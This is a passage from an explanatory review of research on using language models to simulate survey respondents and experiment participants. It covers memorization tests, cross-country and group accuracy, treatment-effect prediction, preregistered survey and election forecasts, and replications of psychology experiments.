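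Both comparisons also used prompts that contained the real willingness figures, so the models could answer with little use of memorized data. The near-zero correlations with only a country's name are better evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the values could have retrieved them by name. But those prompts discouraged the use of memorized statistics, so the researchers also named the survey and asked for its values directly. Of the models tested this way, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini had training cutoffs late enough for the result to be informative, and both failed to reproduce the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 8.0 points, no better than the 7.6 points that Claude 3.5 Haiku had achieved from country names alone.

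The models are unlikely to have memorized these values. The survey's website shows them only when a visitor points at a country or looks it up, which may have kept them out of the training data. The models could still have memorized results from the World Values Survey, which appear in many articles and tables.

### How much a country's name contributes

Adding a country's name to the prompt can help more than it did in the climate study. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using two small open models and 42 questions. For each question, Wang correlated the countries' real averages with their simulated averages. When the prompt for Qwen 2.5 gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to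 0.52. With a full profile of 20 traits, it was 0.44. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports similar correlations, 0.63 and 0.65, for a Claude model on two survey indices across the 27 EU countries.

The type of question may explain the contrast with the climate study. Wang's models did best on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country, which may differ from what its residents say about themselves. People often comment publicly on whether Italians trust their parliament, but probably rarely on how many of their neighbours Italians think would pay for climate action.

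On 11 of the 42 questions, the simulation ranked the countries backwards. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. Most of this error came from the answer scale rather than from a misunderstanding of the cultures. In 10 of the 11 cases, the numbers ran opposite to the question's wording, so a low number could mean strong agreement. Human participants had seen a card with labels, while the prompt gave only a range of numbers. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, the model stopped ranking countries backwards on these questions.

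Qwen's accuracy was fairly even across countries, with average errors between 16 and 22 percent of the scale. But its answers were on average 0.36 points too high in Finland and 1.40 points too high in Bulgaria, so comparisons between the two countries were off by about a point on average. Simply estimating a country's answers from the average of its neighbours gave a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18 percent for Qwen.

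### Health attitudes in English and Chinese

In *Implicit bias in digital health*, Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) examined whether models represent some groups' attitudes better than others'. They put 42 questions from the World Values Survey to two American models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3. One question was whether the government should raise health spending or cut taxes. Each model answered every question 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The prompts did not describe a person, so the researchers compared the models' default answers with those of real groups in ten countries.

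Their measure, fidelity, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and the group's. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

distance = √(½ × sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)).

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no answers in common have a distance of 1.

Fidelity was higher for university graduates than for people with less education under every model and in both languages. It was also higher for people aged 50 and over than for younger people, though less consistently. The table shows the test statistics, with negative numbers meaning higher fidelity for graduates or the older group.

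| Model | Education, English | Education, Chinese | Age, English | Age, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.26 | −1.98 | −3.06 | −2.24 |
| GPT-5 | −4.63 | −5.25 | −2.63 | −2.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −3.11 | −2.83 | −1.48 | −2.99 |
| Qwen 3 | −4.68 | −3.89 | −1.96 | −1.72 |

All eight education differences are statistically significant, as are five of the eight age differences. The test statistics reflect how consistently one group came out ahead across the 42 questions, not how large its lead was. If each question counted once, the most extreme value would be about −5.6, so GPT-5's −5.25 means graduates had the advantage on nearly every question.

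Gao and colleagues give one example of the size of the education gap, in which GPT-5's median fidelity is 0.65 for graduates and 0.58 for others. In the text, they attribute these medians and a test statistic of −5.25 to English prompts, but their table lists that statistic under Chinese prompts, so it is unclear which language the medians come from. They give only test statistics for age, so the size of that gap is unknown. The article also gives inconsistent dates, placing the models in May 2024 but their training cutoffs at the end of that year.

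The education gap may come partly from how much people in each group agree. On average, a model chose the same option in over 80 percent of its answers to a question. A model that always gives the majority's answer would have a fidelity of 0.67 for a group that splits 80–20 and 0.51 for a group that splits 60–40, although it identifies the majority correctly in both. That difference is more than twice the 0.07 in the GPT-5 example. Gao and colleagues found higher fidelity where opinion was more concentrated, but their comparison by education does not adjust for that concentration.

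The same could be true of age, since Gao and colleagues suggest that news media and books contain a lot of text about older people's health. Or people over 50 may agree with each other more on these questions. Either way, models' default answers don't favour the same age group in every survey. Santurkar and colleagues found, by contrast, that default answers were a poor match for Americans aged 65 or older.

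In a supplementary test, Gao and colleagues prompted GPT-5 with personas for three groups. Fidelity rose for all three, including from 0.32 to 0.66 for Lebanese women over 50. A group can therefore be fairly easy to simulate even if its opinions are far from a model's default answers.

### Whether models do better on their home population

If training data from a country make a model better at representing its people, Chinese models should have an advantage with Chinese respondents. Gao and colleagues found some support for this, but the results depended heavily on the language of the prompt. With English prompts, DeepSeek's fidelity to Chinese opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5. With Chinese prompts, DeepSeek scored 0.60. For American opinion, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with English prompts and 0.62 with Chinese ones.

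*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on a questionnaire about moral values and on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax fraud can be justified.

 

All 20 models gave answers more similar to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) was about 0.30 higher for Americans, and this lead was only 0.03 smaller in the Chinese models. Writing the prompts in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made little difference. On the moral questionnaire, part of the lead could arise because Chinese participants disagree more with each other. Even their own average was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, but every model's lead was much larger than this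 difference.

*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions for particular people, unlike the two studies above. It covers 2,457 Americans and 2,000 Chinese people, with five questions per country, and counts only exact matches. Scores can be compared between models within a country but not between the two countries, because the American persona prompts included party and ideology, while the Chinese ones contained only gender, age, education and income.

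Models were not consistently more accurate on questions from their own country, and on most questions they scored about the same. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had its clearest lead on an American question about abortion, where it predicted 53 percent of people's answers correctly and no other model exceeded 46 percent. The clearest lead on a Chinese question was by another Chinese model, Qwen2.5, on whether a rich person deserves better medical services.

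| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 (China) | 55% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11% | 57% | 27% |

Random guessing among the four answers would have been right 25 percent of the time. Three of the models did much worse than that for people with low incomes, so they must have kept choosing answers that few of these people gave. Qwen2.5 was more accurate for this group because it gave the same answer for 99.89 percent of the low-income personas, and that answer happened to be right more often than any other.

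Models also differed in which American party they simulated more accurately. On abortion, DeepSeek-V3 was right for 65 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans, while GPT-4o was right for 22 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans. This difference did not follow country of origin, since Llama-3.3, an American model, resembled the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, resembled the American GPT-4o.

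Chinese prompts did not consistently improve accuracy for the Chinese sample, and DeepSeek-V3 gained little from them on most questions. The sample came from an online political survey, and 1,662 of the 2,000 people had a college degree, so a model could be accurate for this sample without being accurate for the Chinese population.

### The age gap in loneliness

A model can also get a difference between groups right in one country and wrong in another. Li and colleagues' study of loneliness, published in October 2026, covers France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four, adults aged 18 to 34 reported more loneliness than adults aged 65 or older. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's on the scale from 3 to 9, so a positive number means a simulation made the older group lonelier.

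| Country | Human | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.93 | −0.23 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | −0.86 | +0.65 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | −0.63 | +0.39 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.74 | −0.47 |

Younger adults reported being lonelier than older adults. Mistral reversed this gap in every country, though only barely in Sweden, and Terra reversed it in Italy and Poland. Both models were within about half a point of the real average for younger adults, but overstated older adults' loneliness by 0.6 to 2 points. A charity that relied on them might direct its help to pensioners even though younger adults reported more loneliness. The errors fit the stereotype of the lonely old person, but Li and colleagues say their design can't show whether the stereotype caused them.

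Terra evidently had better information than its simulated participants suggest. When the researchers asked it for the distribution of scores in each age group, the age gaps in its answers were −0.95 in France and −0.85 in Italy, both almost exactly right. In Poland and Sweden, they were −0.59 and −0.69, too small but in the right direction. So a lack of training data about older Europeans can't fully explain the reversed gaps.

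The simulated gaps were also sensitive to small changes in wording. Across three introductions with the same meaning, Terra's gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 to +0.90. DeepSeek's gap had the right sign in all 12 combinations of country and introduction. But its estimates for older adults are less certain, because with one introduction only 41 to 44 of the 50 answers per country were usable, and several of the discarded answers indicated low loneliness.

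Stating a person's age did not reliably make the group averages more accurate either. A single estimate for a whole country has an average error of at least half the real gap between the two age groups. Simulations that stated the age had a smaller error than this minimum in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, while asking for the distribution gave a smaller error in 11.

None of the three models reliably identifies which country has the largest age gap. Sweden has the largest in the human data, but DeepSeek's simulation ranks it third, behind France and Italy. The human data don't establish the order of the other three countries. Italy has the smallest gap in the randomly recruited sample, at −0.89, but the second largest in the volunteer sample, at −1.35. Researchers would need larger human samples to test a model's ranking of these countries.

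## Experiments and elections the model could not have read about

Powdthavee and Geiger compared older and newer versions of a model to check whether it had memorized a survey. A more direct check is to test a model on results that became public only after its training data ended. Researchers have done this with experiments, new survey questions and the American elections of November 2026. In the experiments and one of the surveys, the models were fairly good at predicting which texts or questions produce higher answers, but much worse at predicting how large the differences are. In the elections, a simulation did somewhat worse than ordinary polls.

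### From simulated answers to treatment effects

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published the main study of experiments in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of a hypothetical American, the text that one experimental group read, and the question that followed. They did this for every version of the text and compared the average answers to get the simulated treatment effects.

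In this invented experiment, people read one of three messages about a tax on sugary drinks, or no message, and rate their support from 0 to 100:

| | Real average | Simulated average | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 61 | | |
| Health message | 54 | 69 | +4 | +8 |
| Cost message | 52 | 65 | +2 | +4 |
| Celebrity message | 49 | 59 | −1 | −2 |

The simulation overstates support by 11 points even without a message, but the same error is in every row, so it cancels when the effects are calculated. The simulated effects are all twice the real ones, yet their correlation with the real effects is still 1, because doubling every number doesn't change a correlation. A campaign that used the simulation would pick the right message but expect twice its real effect.

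*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects across 476 effects from real experiments. The simulated effects therefore account for about 72 percent of the variation in the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the published paper that combining the two kinds of forecast was more accurate than using either alone, so people and the model probably make partly different mistakes.

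Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many treatments in one large experiment, such as dozens of messages that encourage vaccination. The correlations were lower here, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

Part of the drop could be simple arithmetic. If a model's errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

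correlation = SD(true effects) ÷ √(SD(true effects)² + SD(errors)²).

Suppose the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, as they might across 70 very different experiments, the correlation between predicted and true effects is 0.85. If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, as they might among similar messages with the same goal, the correlation falls to 0.54, although the model is no worse at predicting any single effect. The figure of 0.85 is therefore too optimistic for someone choosing between similar messages.

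Accuracy may also depend on the setting. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a version of the review by Anthis and colleagues, reports that the preprint found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey.

### Experiments from after the training cutoff

Many of the 70 experiments became public only after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the team could check whether the model did worse on those. The correlation for them stayed high, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* describes the preprint's figure as similar to the overall 0.85.

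This is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't mainly repeating findings it had memorized. A model that remembered 80 percent of published results exactly and guessed the rest at random would have a correlation of about 0.8 for the published experiments and zero for the unpublished ones.

Memory could still have made a smaller contribution to the model's accuracy on the published experiments. If the unpublished experiments were easier to predict, the model could have predicted them equally well without memory. The two sets may well differ in difficulty, because researchers tend to leave experiments without a clear result unpublished.

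The comparison also can't rule out help from familiar topics and methods. An experiment from 2023 might test whether voters like a policy better when their own party proposes it. GPT-4 could not have read the result, but political scientists had been running similar experiments for decades, and the model only needed to predict that the new one would turn out like the old ones. This is a useful skill that human experts also rely on, but it works less well when people stop behaving as they did in earlier studies. In Peng and colleagues' headline experiment, for example, accuracy reminders affected the twins but had no measurable effect on people.

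To measure how much familiarity helps, researchers could rate how closely each experiment from after the cutoff resembles earlier published work. If accuracy were equally high for the least similar experiments, the model's skill would probably extend to new designs. If accuracy fell sharply for them, the 0.85 would mostly apply to well-studied topics.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had people play new games and preregistered their predictions for 1,500 games drawn at random from a large set. They built simulated players using human data from a few related games. These players predicted people's first moves better than standard economic models did, and better than the same kind of simulated players without the human data. So models can predict behaviour in situations that nobody has studied before.

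### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley puts them at around twice the real size.

A researcher who relied on such an effect would plan too small a study. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect half as large requires four times as many people. If a simulation predicts an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, that experiment has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting it, and the researcher will probably conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

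One plausible reason for the overestimates is that some people who take online surveys barely read the text, while a model processes every word. If half of the real participants ignored the message and the rest reacted as the simulation predicted, the real effect would be half the simulated one. Simulated participants also have little information besides the message, whereas a real person has years of opinions about taxes, which one paragraph changes only slightly.

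Halving every simulated effect would not work as a general correction. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o mini to predict how often a typical reader would click on different headlines for the same story. The human data came from thousands of tests by the website Upworthy. The simulated effects were only 39 percent as large as the real ones, so halving them would have made them less accurate. The two studies differ in the model, the prompt and the outcome, and any of these could explain why one overestimated effects and the other underestimated them.

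### Accuracy for different groups of Americans

Hewitt and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for women and men, Black and white participants, and Democrats and Republicans. They judged accuracy to be similar across these groups and noted that the real effects differed little between them. Bickley's description of the published results also says the model performed broadly well across groups, but it notes some differences in accuracy in favour of white and Republican samples.

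The advantage for Republicans is the reverse of what Pew found for opinions, where errors were especially large for them. Both can be true, because an error in a group's simulated opinions does not change the estimated treatment effect if the error is the same whichever text people read.

Treatment effects may also be easier to predict than opinions. To predict a group's opinions accurately, a model needs a good deal of information about the group that isn't in the prompt, whereas the prompt for an experiment describes the treatment that causes the effect. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* and compare simulated participants to the online workers whom researchers have long recruited cheaply for experiments. Those workers are not a representative sample, but their average reactions to treatments often resemble those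 of the whole population.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments on how people judge risks, accidents and an adversary's proposals. The simulation gave the correct direction for all three effects when participants decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they discussed the decision in groups. But the human results came out in 2022, before GPT-4o existed, so this test, unlike the unpublished experiments, can't rule out that the model remembered them.

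The comparison with online workers also shows a weakness in the evidence about groups. Unrepresentative samples give the right answer mainly when a treatment affects everyone about equally. In that case, a model could ignore the persona altogether and still predict the effect in each group well. The next table shows an invented model that does this, with effects in percentage points:

| Message | Real effect, Democrats | Real effect, Republicans | Simulated effect, both |
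|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +5 | +5.5 |
| B | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |

The correlation is 0.99 for both parties. But messages A and D work better on Democrats, B and C work better on Republicans, and the model predicts no difference between the parties for any of them. A campaign could not use the model to choose which message to send to each party.

GPT-4 seems to have had a milder form of this problem. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that the preprint's correlations were low for demographic interactions, meaning differences between groups in how they react to a treatment. Equal accuracy for women and men is therefore poor evidence that the model can predict how their reactions differ. The low correlations don't prove that it misunderstands the groups, though, because real differences close to zero are hard for any method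 to predict.

Sample size could account for some of the advantage for white participants. The human effects are themselves estimates, and they are less precise for smaller groups. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the standard error of each human estimate is 1.5 points for white participants and 4 points for Black participants. The correlation with the estimates is then the correlation with the true effects multiplied by

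√(4² ÷ (4² + standard error²)).

A model whose correlation with the true effects is 0.85 for both groups would score 0.80 for white participants and 0.60 for Black participants. Dividing each score by the factor that lowered it removes the false gap. Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for why models score higher for Republicans than for Democrats, since a national sample contains many of both.

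Errors about opinions do not always cancel out, either. If a message raises Democrats' support for a policy from 80 to 86 percent, the effect is 6 points. But if 98 percent of simulated Democrats support the policy without the message, the simulated effect can't exceed 2 points. Smith reports that simulated samples make some answers look nearly universal, so this could happen fairly often on questions where a group leans strongly to one side.

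### New survey questions

A new survey question has no earlier answers for a model to memorize, and researchers can rule out memory completely by registering the model's predictions before anyone answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University did this with a yearly survey of the city of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built 1,271 digital twins from the 2025 survey, each with a demographic profile and one person's answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 predicted the twins' answers to 22 questions that were not in that survey. The team registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, and 1,161 residents then took the new survey.

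The team wanted to know whether simulations can help choose questions for a survey, so they ranked the 22 questions by average answer, once for the twins and once for the people. The rank correlation, which compares the two orderings and ignores the distances between values, was 0.71. Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but dropping them raised the correlation to 0.80, so the old results do not explain the agreement.

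For each question, the team also compared the gaps between groups. The table adds the average size of the gaps, calculated from the team's list of predictions and results without regard to their direction, in standard deviations:

| Groups | Rank correlation | Correct direction | Average simulated gap | Average real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 0.88 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Black and white | 0.68 | 86% | 0.41 | 0.31 |
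| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 71% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.08 | 52% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The simulation predicted very well which questions city residents would answer higher or lower than county residents. When the team split the human sample into random halves, the two halves' rankings also had a correlation of 0.88, so there was little room to do better. The employment result is less certain, because it passed the preregistered threshold only after the team corrected a coding error that had discarded valid simulated answers, and because the human sample included only 51 unemployed people.

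The simulated gaps were too large in three of the four comparisons, partly because the twins' answers varied too little. Their average variance was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes a gap look about 1.3 times as large. That is enough to explain the excess in the racial gaps but not in the employment gaps, which were more than twice the real size. The model's answers apparently rely too much on the idea that unemployed people are worse off in every way. In the simulation, full-time workers were more satisfied with local businesses than unemployed people by 0.95 standard deviations, while the real gap was 0.06.

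The high rank correlations also depend on the direction of the gaps. City residents answer higher on some questions and lower on others, so a model that gets most directions right will get much of the ranking right too. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap, ignoring direction, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county, 0.07 for employment and −0.05 for race. The simulation would usually predict correctly whether Black or white residents will answer higher, but it would not help someone choose the survey questions that divide them most.

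The failure on ideology is harder to interpret because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on these questions, many of which were about everyday things such as windows, walking and local shops. The rankings of these gaps in the two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35. The simulation did worse than that, but a test with national political questions would be more informative.

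Simulations also seem to underestimate how many people will say they don't know. When residents were asked about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, 56 percent said they knew nothing about it, but the simulation predicted 4 percent. Verasight found something similar when it asked Americans a new question, whether they would limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes or leave the rules unchanged. The simulation, which used only demographic personas, put the wrong option in the lead, exaggerated support for both and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

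Missing "don't know" answers can distort a comparison between groups. If 10 percent of homeowners and 40 percent of renters have no opinion on zoning, a model that assigns everyone an opinion invents answers four times as often for renters as for homeowners.

Verasight's simulations of Black and Hispanic respondents' opinions were off by roughly 15 points on average, and some errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. Chance probably contributes to these figures.

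### Fourteen Senate races

Elections are a demanding test because forecasts can be checked against the recorded result instead of a survey that may itself be wrong. They also suit language models, which were trained on an enormous amount of text about how Americans vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. The company froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

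For each state, the team drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population table adjusted to match the 2024 election results and recent figures on party loyalty. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each party. The team compared the forecasts with early returns from November 5 and with polling averages from the day of the forecast.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
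|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Apart from this average lean, the simulation's errors varied between states by about 6.0 points, the square root of 8.3² − 5.7². The same calculation gives about 5.1 points for the polls. Almost two thirds of the difference in squared error therefore comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. The simulation's estimates of which states were better for which party were only a little worse than the polls'.

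Late changes of mind can't explain the extra lean, because both forecasts date from the same day. Part of the reason may be that the personas matched the 2024 electorate, and Democrats did much better in 2026. The model would have had to predict which voters had moved, and it made its largest errors among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Voting history is least useful for predicting how these groups will vote next.

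Verasight also compared its simulated estimates for groups of voters with those from a CNN poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. This may be partly because Verasight asked the model for probabilities. That method avoids the exaggeration that can arise when a model must give a single answer per persona, but it also allows probabilities close to 50 percent for everyone when the model's predictions are uncertain.

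Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits when simulations do badly, but the team strengthened its test by fixing the forecasts in advance and comparing them with polls from the same day. The main weakness is the small number of races. One more correct call would have tied the simulation with the polls. Errors in different states also tend to go in the same direction in a given year, so 14 races provide less evidence than 14 independent elections would.

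Human pollsters also struggled that year. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared the final polls of five organizations in six close Senate races. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every error of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats. This spread suggests that whether simulations can match polls depends a lot on which polls they are compared with. The best of these polls were still far more accurate than the five-week-old averages, and a simulation can't improve in the same way by asking voters again.

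An academic simulation of an earlier election leaned in the opposite direction. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a simulation of the 2024 presidential election in which two models played about one voter for every thousand real ones. The measure here is the Democratic share of the two-party vote, so a one-point error in the share is a two-point error in the margin.

| Model | States called correctly | Average size of error | Average lean towards Democrats |
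|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46 of 51 | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |
| SII-Decision-27B | 47 of 51 | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |

The second model predicted the winner correctly in one more state than the first, even though its error was more than twice as large. This can happen because most states are so safe for one party that even a poor estimate picks the winner. Researchers who simulate a past election also know the result while developing their method, so such a simulation is a weaker test than a forecast.

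GPT-4o mini erred by 4.6 points of margin towards the Democrats in 2024, while Verasight's simulation erred by 5.7 points towards the Republicans in 2026. A pollster who had used the 2024 error to adjust the 2026 forecast would have made it less accurate.

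## Replications of psychology, management and field experiments

GPT-4 was good at predicting the effects of new survey experiments but poor at predicting how those effects differ between groups. A larger set of replications in psychology and management shows the same contrast. It also shows that accuracy depends on an experiment's topic.

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran published scenario experiments, in which participants read a short story and say how they would react. They drew ten articles at random from each of five leading journals and replaced any that a language model could not sensibly repeat, such as those about participants' own memories, bodily reactions or teamwork. Their first version used GPT-4 on 154 experiments. The final version, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, covers 156 and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

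In the prompt, the team asked the model to imagine being a person invited to an experiment, and then gave it the original story and questions. For each experiment, they collected 1.5 times as many simulated answers as there had been participants and repeated the original statistical tests. They counted a significant human effect as replicated if the simulated effect was also significant and in the same direction.

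| | First version, GPT-4 | Final version, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 76% (317 of 417) | 73% to 81% |
| Interactions replicated | 47% (39 of 83) | 46% to 63% |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 72% | 68% to 83% |

### Main effects and interactions

A main effect is the average effect of a treatment, and an interaction is a difference between effects. Suppose an apology raises forgiveness by 1.0 points among women and 0.4 points among men. With equal numbers of women and men, the main effect is 0.7 points and the interaction is 0.6 points. A claim that a treatment works better for one group than another is about an interaction, so the replication rate for interactions, which is the lower of the two, is more relevant for comparing groups.

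This is only indirect evidence about groups of people, though, because many interactions in scenario experiments are between two features of the story, such as whether an apology works better from a friend than from a stranger. The prompts also said little about who the participants were.

The contrast is sharper if we ignore statistical significance. GPT-4 got the direction right for 81 percent of main effects but only 62 percent of interactions. Guessing would get half right, so GPT-4 went about 61 percent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on main effects and 24 percent on interactions.

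Some of the interactions GPT-4 missed may have been flukes. With the same number of participants, the standard error of an interaction between two equally large groups is twice that of the main effect, so published interactions are more likely to be flukes than published main effects. If a third of the 83 interactions were flukes, and GPT-4 matched a quarter of those by luck, its rate for the real ones would be 58 percent, still well below its 76 percent for main effects.

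GPT-4 predicted the size of main effects less accurately. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.32 in the simulation and 0.24 in people. The rank correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.46, much lower than the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found for survey experiments. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues recorded every human effect as positive, so getting the direction right does little to raise their correlation.

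Only 19 percent of the simulation's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the original effect. Given the relative sizes of the original and simulated samples, just under 80 percent of a perfect simulation's intervals would have contained it, rather than 95 percent, because the original effects are also estimates from limited samples.

### Unevenness between subjects

GPT-4 replicated main effects at similar rates in management journals (74 percent) and psychology journals (77 percent). It replicated 14 of 45 interactions in management and 25 of 38 in psychology. These samples are small, and effects from the same article are not independent. Still, a researcher who checked only the main effects would not have seen that the model might be much worse at interactions in management.

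Hullman and colleagues report that the replication rate for main effects in this project fell from 77 to 42 percent on socially sensitive subjects like race and gender. Results in the first version suggest that race matters more than gender. The odds of replicating were about a quarter as high for studies involving race or ethnicity as for other studies, which would lower a rate of 77 percent to about 45 percent. For studies involving ethics, the odds were a little over half as high, which would lower the rate to about 65 percent. Gender made no significant difference.

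Simulated effects in studies involving race were also more likely to point the wrong way. Ning Li, who led the project, offers an explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. Developers train their models to avoid offensive answers, and the models tended to give ethically "safe" ones even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms. For example, if people rate job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower, a model may rate them the same as other applicants, and the simulation will show no discrimination.

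Smaller human effects could explain part of the drop in studies of race, since small effects were harder to replicate, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Based on the relationship that Cui and colleagues estimated, the effects would have to be about 0.30 lower on the correlation scale to explain the whole drop, which is more than the average human effect.

Accuracy can vary within a single field too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The largest Qwen model replicated seven of the nine, while a small one failed on six. Nearly all the models failed on at least one, most often an experiment about how waiting times affect purchases.

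Accuracy can vary between questions in the same experiment. In a shopping experiment that varied brands and promotions, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that several models predicted the pattern of brand choices well, with correlations above 0.85. But when predicting whether people would buy at all, most models either gave the same answer in every condition or got the pattern backwards.

### Effects that people did not show

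The three models produced significant main effects in 68 to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If the true effects were all zero, the usual test should give a significant result only about 5 percent of the time.

Cui and colleagues suggest that some of these effects may be real but too weak for the original studies to detect. Li's other explanation is that people's minds wander, while repeated answers from one model are much alike. Suppose a change in a story shifts the average answer by 0.1 points, with 100 participants reading each version. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the shift is about half its standard error. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it is 2.4 times its standard error and is statistically significant.

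*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation, because effects came out too large when the researchers made the models' word choice less random. Its main result is more encouraging, since the models seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate when other researchers repeated the studies with people. However, the paper covers only 14 studies, while Cui and colleagues tested hundreds of effects.

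With false positives this common, a significant simulated effect is weak evidence that an idea works. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 50 percent chance of working, and GPT-4 then produces a significant effect in the predicted direction. If false positives are equally likely in both directions, the chance rises to 68 percent. If they are all in the predicted direction, as they might be when the prediction sounds plausible, the chance rises only to 51 percent.

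### What happens when researchers screen ideas this way

In an invented example, a researcher has 20 ideas for experiments about office life and 20 about race. Half the ideas in each subject would produce the predicted effect in people. The researcher simulates all 40 experiments and keeps those with a significant effect in the predicted direction. The numbers below are based roughly on the rates above, assuming that false positives are equally common in both subjects.

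| | Office life | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that would work | 10 | 10 |
| Kept after the simulation | 8 | 4 |
| Ideas that would not work | 10 | 10 |
| Kept after the simulation | 4 | 4 |
| Share of kept ideas that would work | 67% | 50% |

The researcher then tests 12 ideas about office life on people and confirms eight, and tests eight ideas about race and confirms four. Readers of the results would think that there was twice as much to discover about office life, although both subjects started with ten good ideas. The results leave out the six good ideas about race that the simulation rejected, because nobody tested them on people.

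Keeping only the largest simulated effects would probably favour office life even more. In the first version of Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4 overstated effects on average, but relative to the human effects, its effects were about 0.17 lower in studies of race than in other studies.

### Field experiments in economics

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as labour-market discrimination and household finance. The experiments had 1,261 conclusions in total.

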